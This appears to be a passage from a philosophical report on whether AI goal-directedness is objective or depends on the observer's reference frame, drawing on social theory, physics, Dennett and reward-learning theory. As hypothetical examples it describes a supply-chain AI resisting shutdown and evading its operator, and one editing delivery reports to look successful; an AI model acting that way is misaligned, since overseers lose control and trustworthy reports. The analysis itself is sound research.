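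Timaite and Castelle reject the theory because they think it leaves the categories of human and non-human largely unexamined and fails to deal with power and accountability. Here they follow the sociologist Monica Casper, who argued in 1994 that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from the people who hold power. If a faulty door closer and the firm that installed it both count as actors because both made a difference to an injury, the theory gives us no particular reason to question the firm.

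Other sociologists, such as Werner Rammert, try to attribute agency to machines without treating every actor alike. *Extended Creativity* (2025) uses Rammert's model, in which agency has levels. The lowest is the mere capacity to produce effects, and a higher one is the ability to respond to context and choose among alternatives. But a model with levels again describes actors as having more or less agency, which Timaite and Castelle consider a mistake.

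These differences affect what frame-dependence could support. Actor-network theory fits well with the idea that we can draw boundaries in many places, but by itself it doesn't shift responsibility back to developers. The accountability theory does more to shift it back, but it needs a premise about blame and duty that the formal work on agency doesn't contain.

### Social theory and existential-risk scenarios

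*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses social theory to criticize accounts of existential risk. It mainly targets two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people slowly lose control of their institutions without any AI system suddenly seizing power. Jedlička objects that both treat technology as "the primary locus of agency" and people as more or less static onlookers. Both scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but don't account for feedback that would limit them.

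People have resisted new technology before, which is a reason to expect reactions to AI. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, film and television writers have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also argues that expectations themselves have effects, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Belief that very powerful AI is close could likewise lead people to speed up its development, restrain it or stop it. Jedlička calls the point at which such reactions redirect the technology a social singularity.

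This criticism of the two scenarios is persuasive, though revolts against machines have often failed, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. It is weaker against goal-directed risk models, because Jedlička does not rule out attempts by AI systems to take control and accepts that they might happen regardless of public debate. The criticism also doesn't depend on a relational account of agency. Jedlička writes that individuals and organisations "possess agency", so the objection is that the scenarios overlook some important agents, not that nobody can possess agency.

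### The inference in nine steps

None of these critics needs the formal results to make a case. But someone who accepted those results could use them to argue for the relational critique as follows:

1. A system is an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does in light of them.
2. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the observer supplies, and these choices together make up a reference frame.
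3. The choice of frame is arbitrary, because no fact about the system and no purpose of the inquiry favours one frame over its rivals.
4. A verdict that depends on an arbitrary choice does not describe a property that the system has by itself.
5. Agency, including the possession of goals, is therefore not a property that an AI system has by itself.
6. People nonetheless settle in practice who and what counts as an agent, by holding one another to account and by granting or refusing licences to act.
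7. Agency therefore consists in these social relations.
8. Goal-directed risk models derive danger from goals that they treat as properties of the AI system by itself.
9. These models therefore start from a mistake, and an analysis of the danger should begin with the social arrangement around the system.

This argument is a reconstruction. Timaite and Castelle do not cite Abel and colleagues, and nobody appears to have published the inference linking the two. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) come closest in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, proposing that goals "need not be intrinsic properties of agents", but they don't cite Abel and colleagues either. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) connects the difficulty of drawing an agent's boundary with the ways agency can spread over social networks. But it aims for a theory that combines social relations with beliefs, goals and partial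 plans, so it would stop well short of step 7.

Abel and colleagues supply the first two steps, and their stronger wording supports the third. They claim that for nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, whether the system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary". If they are right, the arbitrariness applies to goals as well as to the label "agent", as step 5 requires.

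The obvious objection to step 3 is that some frames are more useful than others. A relational theorist can reply that a frame's usefulness depends on who is using it and why. A taxi firm that wants to predict how its driverless cars will behave in traffic may draw the boundary around the car. A lawyer for an injured pedestrian will want a boundary that includes the firm, and a regulator may need to include the remote operators and the insurer as well. People therefore choose frames to suit their purposes, and these people often have conflicting interests and unequal power. With this reply, the theorist gives up step 3 as stated, because a purpose can now favour one frame over another. But social relations now affect the choice of frame itself, whereas in the original argument they enter only at step 6.

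Even so, the formal work gives little support for the move from step 6 to step 7. None of the four choices in a frame involves praise, blame or obligation. If agency is not a property of one system by itself, it might still be a relation between the system and its physical surroundings, or between the system and a method of prediction. A defender of step 7 needs an independent reason to choose accountability over these relations, and must also say where the social network ends, which is another choice of boundary.

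A more modest argument avoids most of these difficulties. If every boundary is a choice, then so is drawing one around the AI model, and whoever draws it there should be able to give a reason. Suchman and Weber say they aim to widen the "frame or unit of analysis" in debates about weapons. Frame-dependence supports that aim well because it removes the presumption that the machine alone is the natural thing to study, but it does not show that the wider frame is correct.

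### Responsibility and the object of risk analysis

For these critics, the main practical consequence concerns blame. Timaite and Castelle expect researchers, critics and corporate lawyers to fight over who is at fault when AI agents fail badly. They use the term "agency washing" for companies shifting blame onto their products, and they fear that legal personhood for AI systems would make this easier. They would prefer public bodies to license AI agents for limited purposes. California has done something similar with self-driving cars. It has both granted and withdrawn permission, and an insurance regime accompanies the licence.

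One can hold developers responsible without accepting any of the relational theory. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), for example, argues that current AI systems have no meaningful agency because their purposes come from outside, and that even the randomness in ChatGPT's answers results from a decision during development. On this view, calling the systems independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them. The argument treats agency as a property that a system could have by itself, which is nearly the opposite of the relational premise.

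The relational theory may even make the complaint about blame harder to state. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes "ethics sinks", in which nobody takes responsibility for a decision and people fail to notice because they have attributed moral agency to the wrong entity. An attribution can be wrong only if something besides the attribution determines which entity has moral agency. The framework accordingly rejects social perception as a basis for moral agency in government, and cites evidence that human-like features and displays of emotion disproportionately influence how people see machines.

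If a company persuaded the public and the courts to consistently blame its software, the software would be an agent by Timaite and Castelle's standard. They could still object that granting it this status was bad policy, but not that it was factually wrong. The policy objection may be enough for their proposals on licensing.

The other consequence concerns what a risk analyst should study. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) holds that "true agency only emerges in relation to others" and that many risks come from agents acting together or at cross-purposes. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has to arrange an appointment with a particular person, finds that person unavailable, and books someone else who is free. *From Fear to Framework* likewise shifts attention from "machine agency in isolation" to whether human oversight and institutional responsibility remain meaningful when many parties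 share in an action. *We the Doomers* traces the split between two camps of AI pessimists to whether they concentrate on the agency of machines or of institutions.

In the standard argument about risk, a goal-directed model predicts that the supply-chain system will resist a shutdown because a shutdown would stop it from doing its job. Someone taking a relational approach would instead ask who gave the system control of its own computers, who profits from leaving it on, and who is responsible for turning it off. These are good questions that a model of the system's goals does not answer. But the answers would be of limited use if the system could get around the person responsible for turning it off, and the goal-directed model predicts that it would try.

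### Was 2025 the year of the AI agent?

Timaite and Castelle end with a forecast based on three questions for people who use AI agents: would you blame or praise the agent for how a task turned out, do you consider it truly answerable for its actions, and would you give it a present and expect something in return? Blame seemed pointless to them because the models of the time did not keep learning from experience. The models would readily explain themselves, but the explanations had a doubtful connection to what had produced the earlier output. To the extent that such questions sounded absurd, Timaite and Castelle could "all but guarantee" that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", just as 2024 had not been.

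This looks overconfident if the phrase is taken in its ordinary sense. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, has a category for AI systems that plan for themselves, use outside tools and carry out chains of actions with less human involvement. Every framework it matches to that category appeared in 2025 or 2026, so in those two years several organisations found agents common enough to need rules.

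For some users, the larger change came after 2025. In *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, Carrigan quotes one who writes of a newer model, "I no longer steer; I commission". Carrigan thinks people could direct the models of 2025 in a sustained way that is no longer possible. This does not measure how many people used agents in 2025, but it suggests that the shift happened over two years rather than in a single year.

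Timaite and Castelle had a more demanding sense in mind, in which AI agency becomes coherent only when people or the law consistently hold AI systems to account. The forecast was much safer in that sense, and probably correct. They cite research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable. Psychologists can study such judgements directly, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that vary how free an AI system is to set its own goals and choose its own means. The experimenters had to specify how self-directed each system was before any participant judged it.

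The forecast can be true in one sense and false in the other because a system can act on the world without anyone treating it as accountable. For example, the Eticas taxonomy includes the hazard of an agent that has permission to delete files and interprets an instruction too broadly. It could delete the files whether or not anyone blamed it.

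## The case that frame-dependent agency is objective enough

Defenders of goal-directed risk models can accept that calling a system an agent requires choosing a frame, but deny that this makes the claim arbitrary. Physicists choose reference frames all the time and still correctly calculate how badly a car will crumple in a crash.

Abel and colleagues invite a comparison with physics by using the term "reference frame" and asking whether agency is an "invariant, measurable property" of a system. They don't develop the comparison, and its value depends on how frames work in physics.

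### Two cars and three observers

A 1,000 kg car travelling at 20 metres per second hits an identical parked car, and the two stick together. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so someone standing at the roadside calculates ½ × 1,000 × 20² = 200,000 joules before the crash. The wreck has twice the mass and moves off at half the speed, which gives ½ × 2,000 × 10² = 100,000 joules. The other 100,000 joules go into bent metal, heat and noise.

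A second observer drives alongside at a steady 10 metres per second, the speed of the two cars' centre of mass. In this observer's frame, each car moves toward the other at 10 metres per second, and together they have 100,000 joules of kinetic energy. The wreck is at rest and has none, so the loss is again 100,000 joules.

A third observer is in a lorry coming the other way at 30 metres per second. Relative to the lorry, the cars move at 50 and 30 metres per second and have 1,700,000 joules of kinetic energy between them. The wreck moves at 40 metres per second and has 1,600,000 joules, so the loss is still 100,000 joules.

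These observers disagree about the energy before impact by a factor of up to 17. An engineer designing the front of the car needs to know how much energy the crash will turn into damage, and can get that number from any of the observers.

The agreement follows from the rule for converting one observer's figures into another's. To switch to a frame moving at a steady velocity u, we subtract u from every velocity. If the cars have total mass M, total momentum P and kinetic energy K relative to the road, their kinetic energy in the new frame is

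K′ = K − uP + ½Mu².

The crash changes K but not M or P, so the two extra terms are the same before and after, and cancel when we subtract one energy from the other.

The rule fails for an observer whose velocity changes during the crash. Someone who measured from the roadside beforehand and from inside the wreck afterwards would see 200,000 joules of kinetic energy fall to zero and overstate the damage by a factor of two. Physicists therefore compare only observers who move at constant velocity. Anyone can check the reason for this restriction, since loose objects in a braking car slide forward with nothing pushing them.

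The example works because it has a defined set of admissible frames, a transformation rule and an invariant. It is far from clear that agency has admissible frames or transformation rules as good as these, so defenders of the objective reading have to show how much objectivity weaker ones can support.

### What goal-directedness should resemble

The crash also has a position on a map, but its coordinates are only labels. Two maps with different grids give it different coordinates, and nothing about the cars explains the difference.

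The velocity of the moving car also depends on a frame, but its velocity relative to the road is a fact about the car and the road. At 20 metres per second, that velocity determines how soon the car will reach the next junction. There is no further fact about how fast the car is "really" going. The energy lost in the crash, by contrast, is an invariant, so we can state it without naming a frame.

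A speed given without a frame is incomplete. *Relationality as the Condition of Physical Theory* makes the general point that, when a quantity changes with the frame, its components in one frame do not fix the underlying object unless we also specify the frame. Once the frame is specified, a claim can be true for everyone, as with "the car is moving at 20 metres per second relative to the road" or "the crash is at square 51 on this map". But specifying the frame is not enough to make a claim interesting. If someone adopts a frame in which rocks want to roll downhill, it is true but not useful to say that a rock has a goal relative to that frame.

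Velocity is the most promising comparison for goal-directedness. Goal-directedness can't be a simple invariant, since the same thermostat had a goal under one standard and none under another. If it is like a coordinate, the relational critics are right that attributing goals reveals only the speaker's choices. But engineers use velocities, which depend on the frame, to calculate damage, which does not. A safety researcher might similarly use an attributed goal to predict something anyone can check without mentioning goals, such as whether a computer will still be running an hour after its operator tries to switch it off.

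Nobody appears to have worked out this comparison for agency in print. *The Frame-Dependent Mind* (Shear 2025), an essay written with a language model for Softmax, a company that builds AI agents, comes closest. Shear calls relativity the clearest example of frame-dependence, says frame-dependence "isn't arbitrary either", and hopes to find the broadest possible invariants for describing artificial agents. But the essay applies the idea to apples, scientific theories and morality, and doesn't identify what would correspond to velocity or lost energy for an agent. The parallel with the crash is therefore this report's reconstruction.

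Shear also warns that even the invariants of physics may have a limited range, because the conditions for constant-velocity frames did not exist just after the Big Bang. Similarly, an invariant found for thermostats and chess programs might not hold for much more capable systems.

### Objectivity as invariance

In *Symmetry* (1952), the mathematician Hermann Weyl identified what is objective with what stays the same under the relevant transformations. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended this idea beyond physics in *Invariances* (2001). For Nozick, a fact is objective if it is invariant under all admissible transformations, and it is more objective the wider the range of transformations that leave it unchanged. This would explain why people expect an objective fact to look the same to different observers.

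Nozick's version is useful because it allows degrees of objectivity, so we can ask whether something is objective enough for a purpose. It also raises the question of who decides which transformations are admissible. Nozick thought that people discover this gradually, revising their view of the transformations as they learn more about what is invariant. Physicists did this when special relativity replaced the rule of subtracting velocities, though at the speed of a car the correction is far too small to matter to an engineer.

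Talal Debs and Michael Redhead, in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention* (2007), accept that objectivity is linked to invariance but argue that convention still has a role, because scientists have to choose among several adequate ways of representing the same thing. If they are right, a human choice in an account of agency doesn't show that the account is subjective. The relational critics would need to show that the choice changes something that should stay the same.

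Applied strictly, however, the standard denies full objectivity to the car's velocity, taken alone, and would also deny it to a goal that appears in some admissible frames but not in others. A defender can accept this and rely on the predictions that people derive from goals, but would then need another reason to take the goals themselves seriously.

### Patterns that are there to be found

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes such a claim by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of matter, and so is the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock Dennett has ever lost. Both points are well defined, but only the centre of gravity is useful to science, and Dennett thinks it deserves to be called real in that sense.

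Dennett makes this more exact with a picture of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, apart from some random errors. Transmitting the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer, as long as there are not too many exceptions. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". As the errors increase, the list of exceptions grows until the rule saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

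Observers still matter on this account, because creatures with different senses or interests might never notice the black and white bands, or might prefer different patterns in the same data. One observer might bet on the next dot using a crude rule that often fails, while another uses a complicated rule that fails less often but takes longer to apply. Both can make money. Observers can choose which pattern to use, but not whether betting on it makes money. Dennett points out that no one has grown rich by betting on the elaborate patterns astrologers find in events, though people have by selling them.

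John Conway's Game of Life shows how this applies to agents. It is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. The rules and the state of every cell are known, so anyone with enough patience can predict the grid's whole future exactly. Some arrangements of cells move across the grid, and mathematicians have proved that enough of them together could form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess.

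To predict what this computer will do next, we could calculate the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or we could treat it as a chess player and look for a good move. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. But it replaces an impossible calculation with one people can do in their heads. That this shortcut works is a fact about the grid, because the same method would predict nothing if applied to a random scatter of cells.

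Risk models also need patterns that hold when someone intervenes. Dennett argues that intentional patterns do, and gives the example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour. To know what to change, we have to describe the passers-by as people who read signs and want lunch.

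### Ella and the thermometer

The philosopher Donald Davidson had already proposed something close to the physics analogy. Dennett quotes him comparing rival interpretations of a person's thoughts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. If this comparison were right, two ways of attributing goals would differ only in notation, and a simple rule would convert one into the other.

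Dennett calls the analogy flawed. Switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction about whether a pond will freeze, but two successful interpretations of a person can lead to different predictions. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, and each attributes occasional failures to noise. Yet Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown is right in that case, but Jones may have been right in just as many others, and Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

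This is a serious difficulty for the objective reading, and it comes from the philosopher who has done most to support it. If two interpretations disagreed about whether an AI system would resist being switched off, their agreement about everything else would be little comfort. However, the indeterminacy is in Ella's beliefs rather than her actions. Dennett also accepts that someone who studied the physical details closely enough might have predicted her decision, though with much more effort. A researcher who can inspect a system's workings may be able to settle the cases that matter most, even if ordinary interpretation can't.

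Millhouse (2021, *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*) tries to give a firmer criterion for real patterns, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern in a strong sense, a short computer program can carry out the interpretation. This should help exclude far-fetched interpretations, since a program that read a chess game into the vibrations of a rock would presumably have to contain most of the game already. It might not help with Ella, because two simple interpretations could still conflict about her.

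### Levels of abstraction

In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), Floridi and Sanders are more explicit about what the observer chooses. They define an observable as a variable with a stated set of possible values and a stated feature it represents, and a level of abstraction as any finite, non-empty set of observables. The observer then has to find out which combinations of values actually occur. For instance, a description of four traffic lights at a junction allows all of them to be green at once, but working lights never are.

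The purpose of the inquiry determines which level is appropriate. Someone tasting a wine needs its acidity and colour, someone buying it needs the price and vintage, and someone storing it needs to know when it will be ready to drink. None of them is describing the wine wrongly, and its acidity doesn't depend on whether the buyer considers it.

Sometimes one level converts easily into another, as when one researcher records people's heights in feet and another records them in metres. Floridi and Sanders also describe a case where it doesn't, in which an observer of a chess game can see which column each piece is in but not which row. A rook that moves along its column seems to stand still and captures seem to happen at random, so the game looks almost senseless. A second observer sees only the rows. Neither could work out the other's record from their own, but together the two records give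 every position and every move.

The chess example may be a better model for agency than the car crash. McGregor and colleagues found no simple rule for converting one attribution of beliefs and goals into another that fits the same behaviour. The chess observers have no such rule either, but they are watching the same game, and each can learn from the other. Their records do have to be consistent. If the first observer recorded a knight entering a column and the second recorded that no knight had moved, at least one of them would have made a mistake.

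Agenthood is one of the five cases on which Floridi and Sanders test their method. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to them, distinguishes the user's view of an artificial agent from the designer's. The designer can see whether a fixed table controls what the program does. If one does, the reply argues, the program is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. A user might get a different impression. But the user and the designer can still agree about everything the program will do, and if they disagreed, the designer could check the table.

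### Holding the frame still

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* denies that frame-relative agency is an arbitrary effect of the observer, and two results from its tests of simulated systems support the denial.

The paper measures control in bits, by calculating how much a choice of actions can affect what later happens outside the system. In one simulation, an external schedule sets the next state of the world whatever the supposed agent does. A modeller who mistakes the schedule for the agent's action finds one bit of control, as if the agent could freely choose between two outcomes, while the correct model gives zero. A visitor to a house where a timer runs the boiler could make the same mistake by assuming that a disconnected thermostat controls it. The visitor could discover the error by turning the dial and seeing that nothing happens. A frame can therefore be wrong about what an intervention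 would do, and people can find this out by intervening.

The other result comes from changing the system while keeping the modeller's choices fixed. A simulated agent can suffer internal damage that the modeller's description leaves out. The paper tests whether the states in that description behave like stable objects over two steps of the simulation. All of them fail when the agent can't repair itself, and none fail when it can. The modeller describes both versions in the same terms, so the difference has to come from the system.

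The simulations also show how much time limits affect an agent's control. Two versions of the simulated world offer the same median control over a single step, about 1.05 bits. Over two steps, the version in which a move's effect depends on when the agent makes it offers 1.66 bits, and the other offers 1.12. Modellers who looked equally far ahead would get the same figures.

These simulations are tiny, and *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* does not claim to establish anything about goals. But it gives good evidence that control can be relative to a description and still be a matter of fact. A goal-directed risk model also requires that the system use its control in a consistent direction.

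### Agency as what a description leaves out

The physicist Carlo Rovelli offers less support for this case. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), he holds that agency refers partly to "a manner of description" and depends on ignoring some of the physical links between events. A gas heats up when compressed, whether a person is pushing a piston or the wind is driving air down a mountainside. In an account of the gas, the person and the wind are both agents, only because the account leaves out what made them move. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an agent in the same sense.

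Rovelli distinguishes this from the independent agency of people, whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. But independent agency also depends on what observers know. If researchers learned to trace every step inside an AI system, it would stop being an independent agent by this definition, even though its behaviour had not changed. If agency measured only what we have chosen or been forced to ignore, it would be a poor guide to danger.

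Rovelli does find something more physical in it, however. A choice among N alternatives generates log₂N bits of information, which must have a source. In his simplest model, a hot body occasionally passes some heat to one of N cooler bodies. The cooler bodies all start with the same energy on average, and afterwards one has more, so the interaction has in effect picked it out. The flow of heat from hot to cold also increases entropy, and the size of the increase limits how many alternatives there can be. With no difference in temperature, there is no choice. Whether one body is hotter than another doesn't depend on us, even though we decide which large-scale variables to track.

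Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, class this as a weak account because it counts every interacting system as an agent. They require an agent to organise information about its surroundings into some kind of model that guides its later interactions. They call their own account "eminently perspectival", since an ant is an agent at one scale and the anthill is an agent at another. They still regard the question of which systems meet the definition as empirical.

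Barzegar and colleagues still set a very low bar for agency. They allow that an atom could qualify if we treat it as a collection of particles, though not if we treat it as a single thing. Neither their account nor Rovelli's captures what makes a goal-directed system worrying, which is that it steers toward an outcome despite obstacles. If somebody moves the cooler bodies out of reach, Rovelli's hot body doesn't look for another way to warm them. His account is a good reason to distrust the word "agent" on its own, but it does little to show that this kind of steering depends on the observer.

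### What "objective enough" requires

*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, defines agency by how a system acts, as Grey and Segerie do. It describes agents as behaving "as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". That suggests a standard that the objective reading might meet.

Goal-directedness is objective enough for safety reasoning if admissible frames agree on what the system will do under the interventions that matter. These are things people might do to the system or its surroundings, such as switching it off, retraining it, withdrawing its permissions or ceasing to monitor it. Observers must describe the results in terms that every frame can record, such as whether a computer is still running. We can write the condition more exactly. Let P_F(o | i) be the probability that frame F gives to outcome o if someone carries out intervention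 i. Then for any two admissible frames F and G, and for every intervention and outcome that matters,

|P_F(o | i) − P_G(o | i)| ≤ ε,

where ε is too small to change the decision at hand.

The thermostat passes easily, because two engineers can disagree about whether it is an agent and still predict the same behavior. One says it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and the other says it is a switch that closes when its sensor is cold. If someone opens a window in winter, both predict that the boiler will come on. If someone holds a cup of hot tea against the sensor, both predict that the boiler will go off, though the first engineer has to add that the thermostat now "believes" the room is warm.

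Agreement alone isn't enough, since everyone might have credited the thermostat with what the timer did. The definition therefore covers only admissible frames, which must predict well and be testable by intervention. Agreement on average isn't enough either. Brown and Jones agree about Ella on most days, but their frames would still fail the definition because they disagree on the prediction that matters most.

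A hypothesis about a system's goal helps predict what the system would do under interventions that nobody has tried, which are often the ones that matter most. A complete table of what the system would do under every intervention would satisfy the definition without mentioning a goal, but nobody has such a table for a complicated system. Similarly, an engineer would not need velocity to predict the outcome of a car crash if every possible crash had already been tested.

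Filling in the table this way is risky, because a goal that fits every past observation may not fit the system's behavior in new circumstances. Suppose one analyst thinks a supply-chain system aims to deliver goods on time, while another thinks it aims to score well in the delivery reports that managers read. As long as the reports are accurate, the analysts make the same predictions. Their predictions differ once the system can edit the reports. If both frames are admissible, goal-directedness is not objective enough in this case, but the analysts can also use their disagreement to work out which experiment to run.

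Even if the frames agree, agency still differs from physics because describing AI systems as goal-directed might change them, if the descriptions enter training data or influence how developers train the next model. In the discussion under the forum post *Agency is not a natural kind*, the post's author recalls that Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice was useful, and describing the uranium this way did not change how it behaved. The definition can handle this difference for an AI system whose training has stopped, but for the system's successors, the choice of frame may itself be one of the interventions that matter.

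## Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

The standard for "objective enough" compares only admissible frames, so it is of little use if people can admit or exclude frames as they please. Abel and colleagues sometimes suggest that people can, as when they call the choice of causal variables "an arbitrary upstream commitment". But they then claim only that some cases have at least two plausible choices.

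Abel and colleagues show each time that the observer has to add something to the facts before reaching a verdict. Some additions can still be better than others, as their own examples suggest. Bohr's stick belongs inside the boundary if we are asking how far the person holding it can reach, but outside if we are asking how firmly the person is gripping it. Similarly, anyone who wants to know what will happen when the occupant turns the thermostat's dial needs a model that includes the occupant. The purpose of the inquiry favours one frame in each case, so the choice is not arbitrary. Their suggestion of choosing frames by predictive power supports the same conclusion.

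An arbitrary choice can be harmless if a rule converts one description into another, as with feet and metres. Some descriptions of goals can be converted this way.

### A conversion rule for rewards

Ng, Harada and Russell published the rule in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They start with a system that collects rewards as it moves between states, and assign every state a number called its potential. Each step from state s to state s′ by action a then earns a new reward:

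R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here R is the old reward, Φ is the potential, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The potential of any final state must be zero.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for leaving a room by the left door and 0 for leaving by the right door, and either choice ends the task. If the room has a potential of 5 and the end state has a potential of 0, the rewards become 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 and 0 + 0 − 5 = −5. The left door is still better by one point. One observer may say that the robot is collecting a prize and another that it is keeping a penalty small, but both predict the same choice.

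Longer routes work the same way. If the robot first crosses a corridor with a potential of 2, and we ignore discounting, the first step adds 2 − 5 = −3 and the second adds 0 − 2 = −2. The total is −5 again, because the corridor's potential is added once and subtracted once. Every route from the room to the end of the task loses the same five points, so the ranking of routes can't change. The extra terms in the car crash cancelled for much the same reason.

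Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless we assume more about the environment. This is a clean transformation rule, and McGregor and colleagues found nothing like it for attributions of beliefs and goals. The results are compatible because McGregor and colleagues let the theorist invent the world in which the system believes it is acting, while in Ng, Harada and Russell's setting the observers agree about the world and differ only over the rewards.

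Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues extend the idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) by asking which changes to a reward function matter for which purposes. They argue that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. This is close to the standard for goal-directedness set out earlier, and it shows where the comparison with feet and metres stops working.

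Two descriptions of a system's rewards can predict the same behaviour until its environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 0 give the same average as rewards of 2 and 2, so a system that maximises its average reward will behave identically with either set. It will reject the action if it can get a certain reward of 3 instead. But if the first outcome becomes nine times as likely as the second, the averages are 3.6 and 2, and only a system with the first set of rewards will take the action.

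Skalse and colleagues point out that rewards for impossible events can take any value without affecting the best policy. This is a serious problem for goal-directed risk models, which often concern systems that have gained new abilities. As long as the supply-chain system can't edit its delivery reports, we can't tell from its optimal behaviour how much it would value doing so. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes in its review of earlier work that observing a system in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Here, that would help only if the system could edit its reports in at least one of those environments.

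### The chess program that wants to lose

Reward shaping also assumes that the system chooses the best actions for its rewards. Real systems make mistakes, and once we allow for them, we have to infer the goal and the way of planning together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how badly this inference can fail. It defines a planner p as a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy, p(R). The planner contains all of the system's rationality, biases and errors.

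Their first theorem is that any reward can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. A more troubling case comes from reversing everything. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A chess program that plays well may want to win and be good at planning, or it may want to lose and be so bad at planning that it keeps playing winning moves. Watching more games can't show which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation.

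Complexity gives us little reason to reject the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and by this measure the two explanations are almost equally complex, because reversing the planner and the reward takes very little extra code. Some absurd explanations are even among the shortest, including one that says the system gets a reward at every moment for doing whatever it does.

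They argue less formally that the explanation of human behaviour we would find reasonable is much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of every such bias. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language that writes their favourite explanation as a single 0.

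This is the best formal support for saying that the choice of goal is arbitrary. However, reversing both the planner and the reward is itself a conversion rule, and it leaves every prediction about the program's moves unchanged. A problem arises when someone keeps one half of the explanation and replaces the other. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that infers what a person wants and then pursues it with a better planner. If the machine gets the sign of the reward wrong, it will competently pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

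The same danger arises in forecasting what a more capable version of a system will do. Suppose an engineer gives the chess program more time to search and it wins more games. Anyone who thought it wanted to win expected this, while someone who thought it wanted to lose has to say that the extra time made its planning more perverse. They can say this after every upgrade, but only by working out what the ordinary explanation predicts and then restating it in terms of a desire to lose.

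Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. People often agree about one another's preferences, so they must share some of these assumptions, but not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This gives relational critics a reasonable point about people. In a goal-directed risk model, the main assumption is explicitly that the system is competent. This may be false of a particular system, but we can test it by giving the system tasks.

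### Can we convert one boundary into another?

A frame includes boundaries as well as goals. The most developed proposal for boundaries is *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021). A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a possible state of its environment, and each entry is the world that results from combining them. There are many ways to divide the same world into rows and columns.

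Suppose the boiler has a safety cut-out, so that it sometimes doesn't fire when the thermostat signals it to. The temperature of the room is then a function f(x, y, z) of the thermostat's signal x, the boiler's response y and the weather z. If we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, the rows are the values of x and the columns are combinations of y and z. If we include the boiler, the rows are combinations of x and y, and the columns are the values of z. Garrabrant and colleagues call the first move externalizing and the second internalizing. The temperature for any x, y and z is the same in both tables.

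An earlier post by Garrabrant, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, says that an agent can ensure an outcome if at least one of its options produces that outcome whatever the environment does. The thermostat alone can't ensure a warm room, because the boiler may cut out. The thermostat and boiler together can, as long as the weather is never too cold for them. Whether the agent can ensure a warm room therefore depends on where the boundary is drawn, but anyone who knows f can work out the answer for each boundary and see why the answers differ.

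The theory also has a general kind of map between tables, called a morphism. One function, g, takes each option a in the first table to an option in the second. Another, h, goes the other way and takes each environment e′ in the second table to one in the first. The two functions must satisfy

a · h(e′) = g(a) ⋆ e′,

where the dot and the star stand for looking up an entry in the first and second tables. In other words, matching choices have to lead to the same world.

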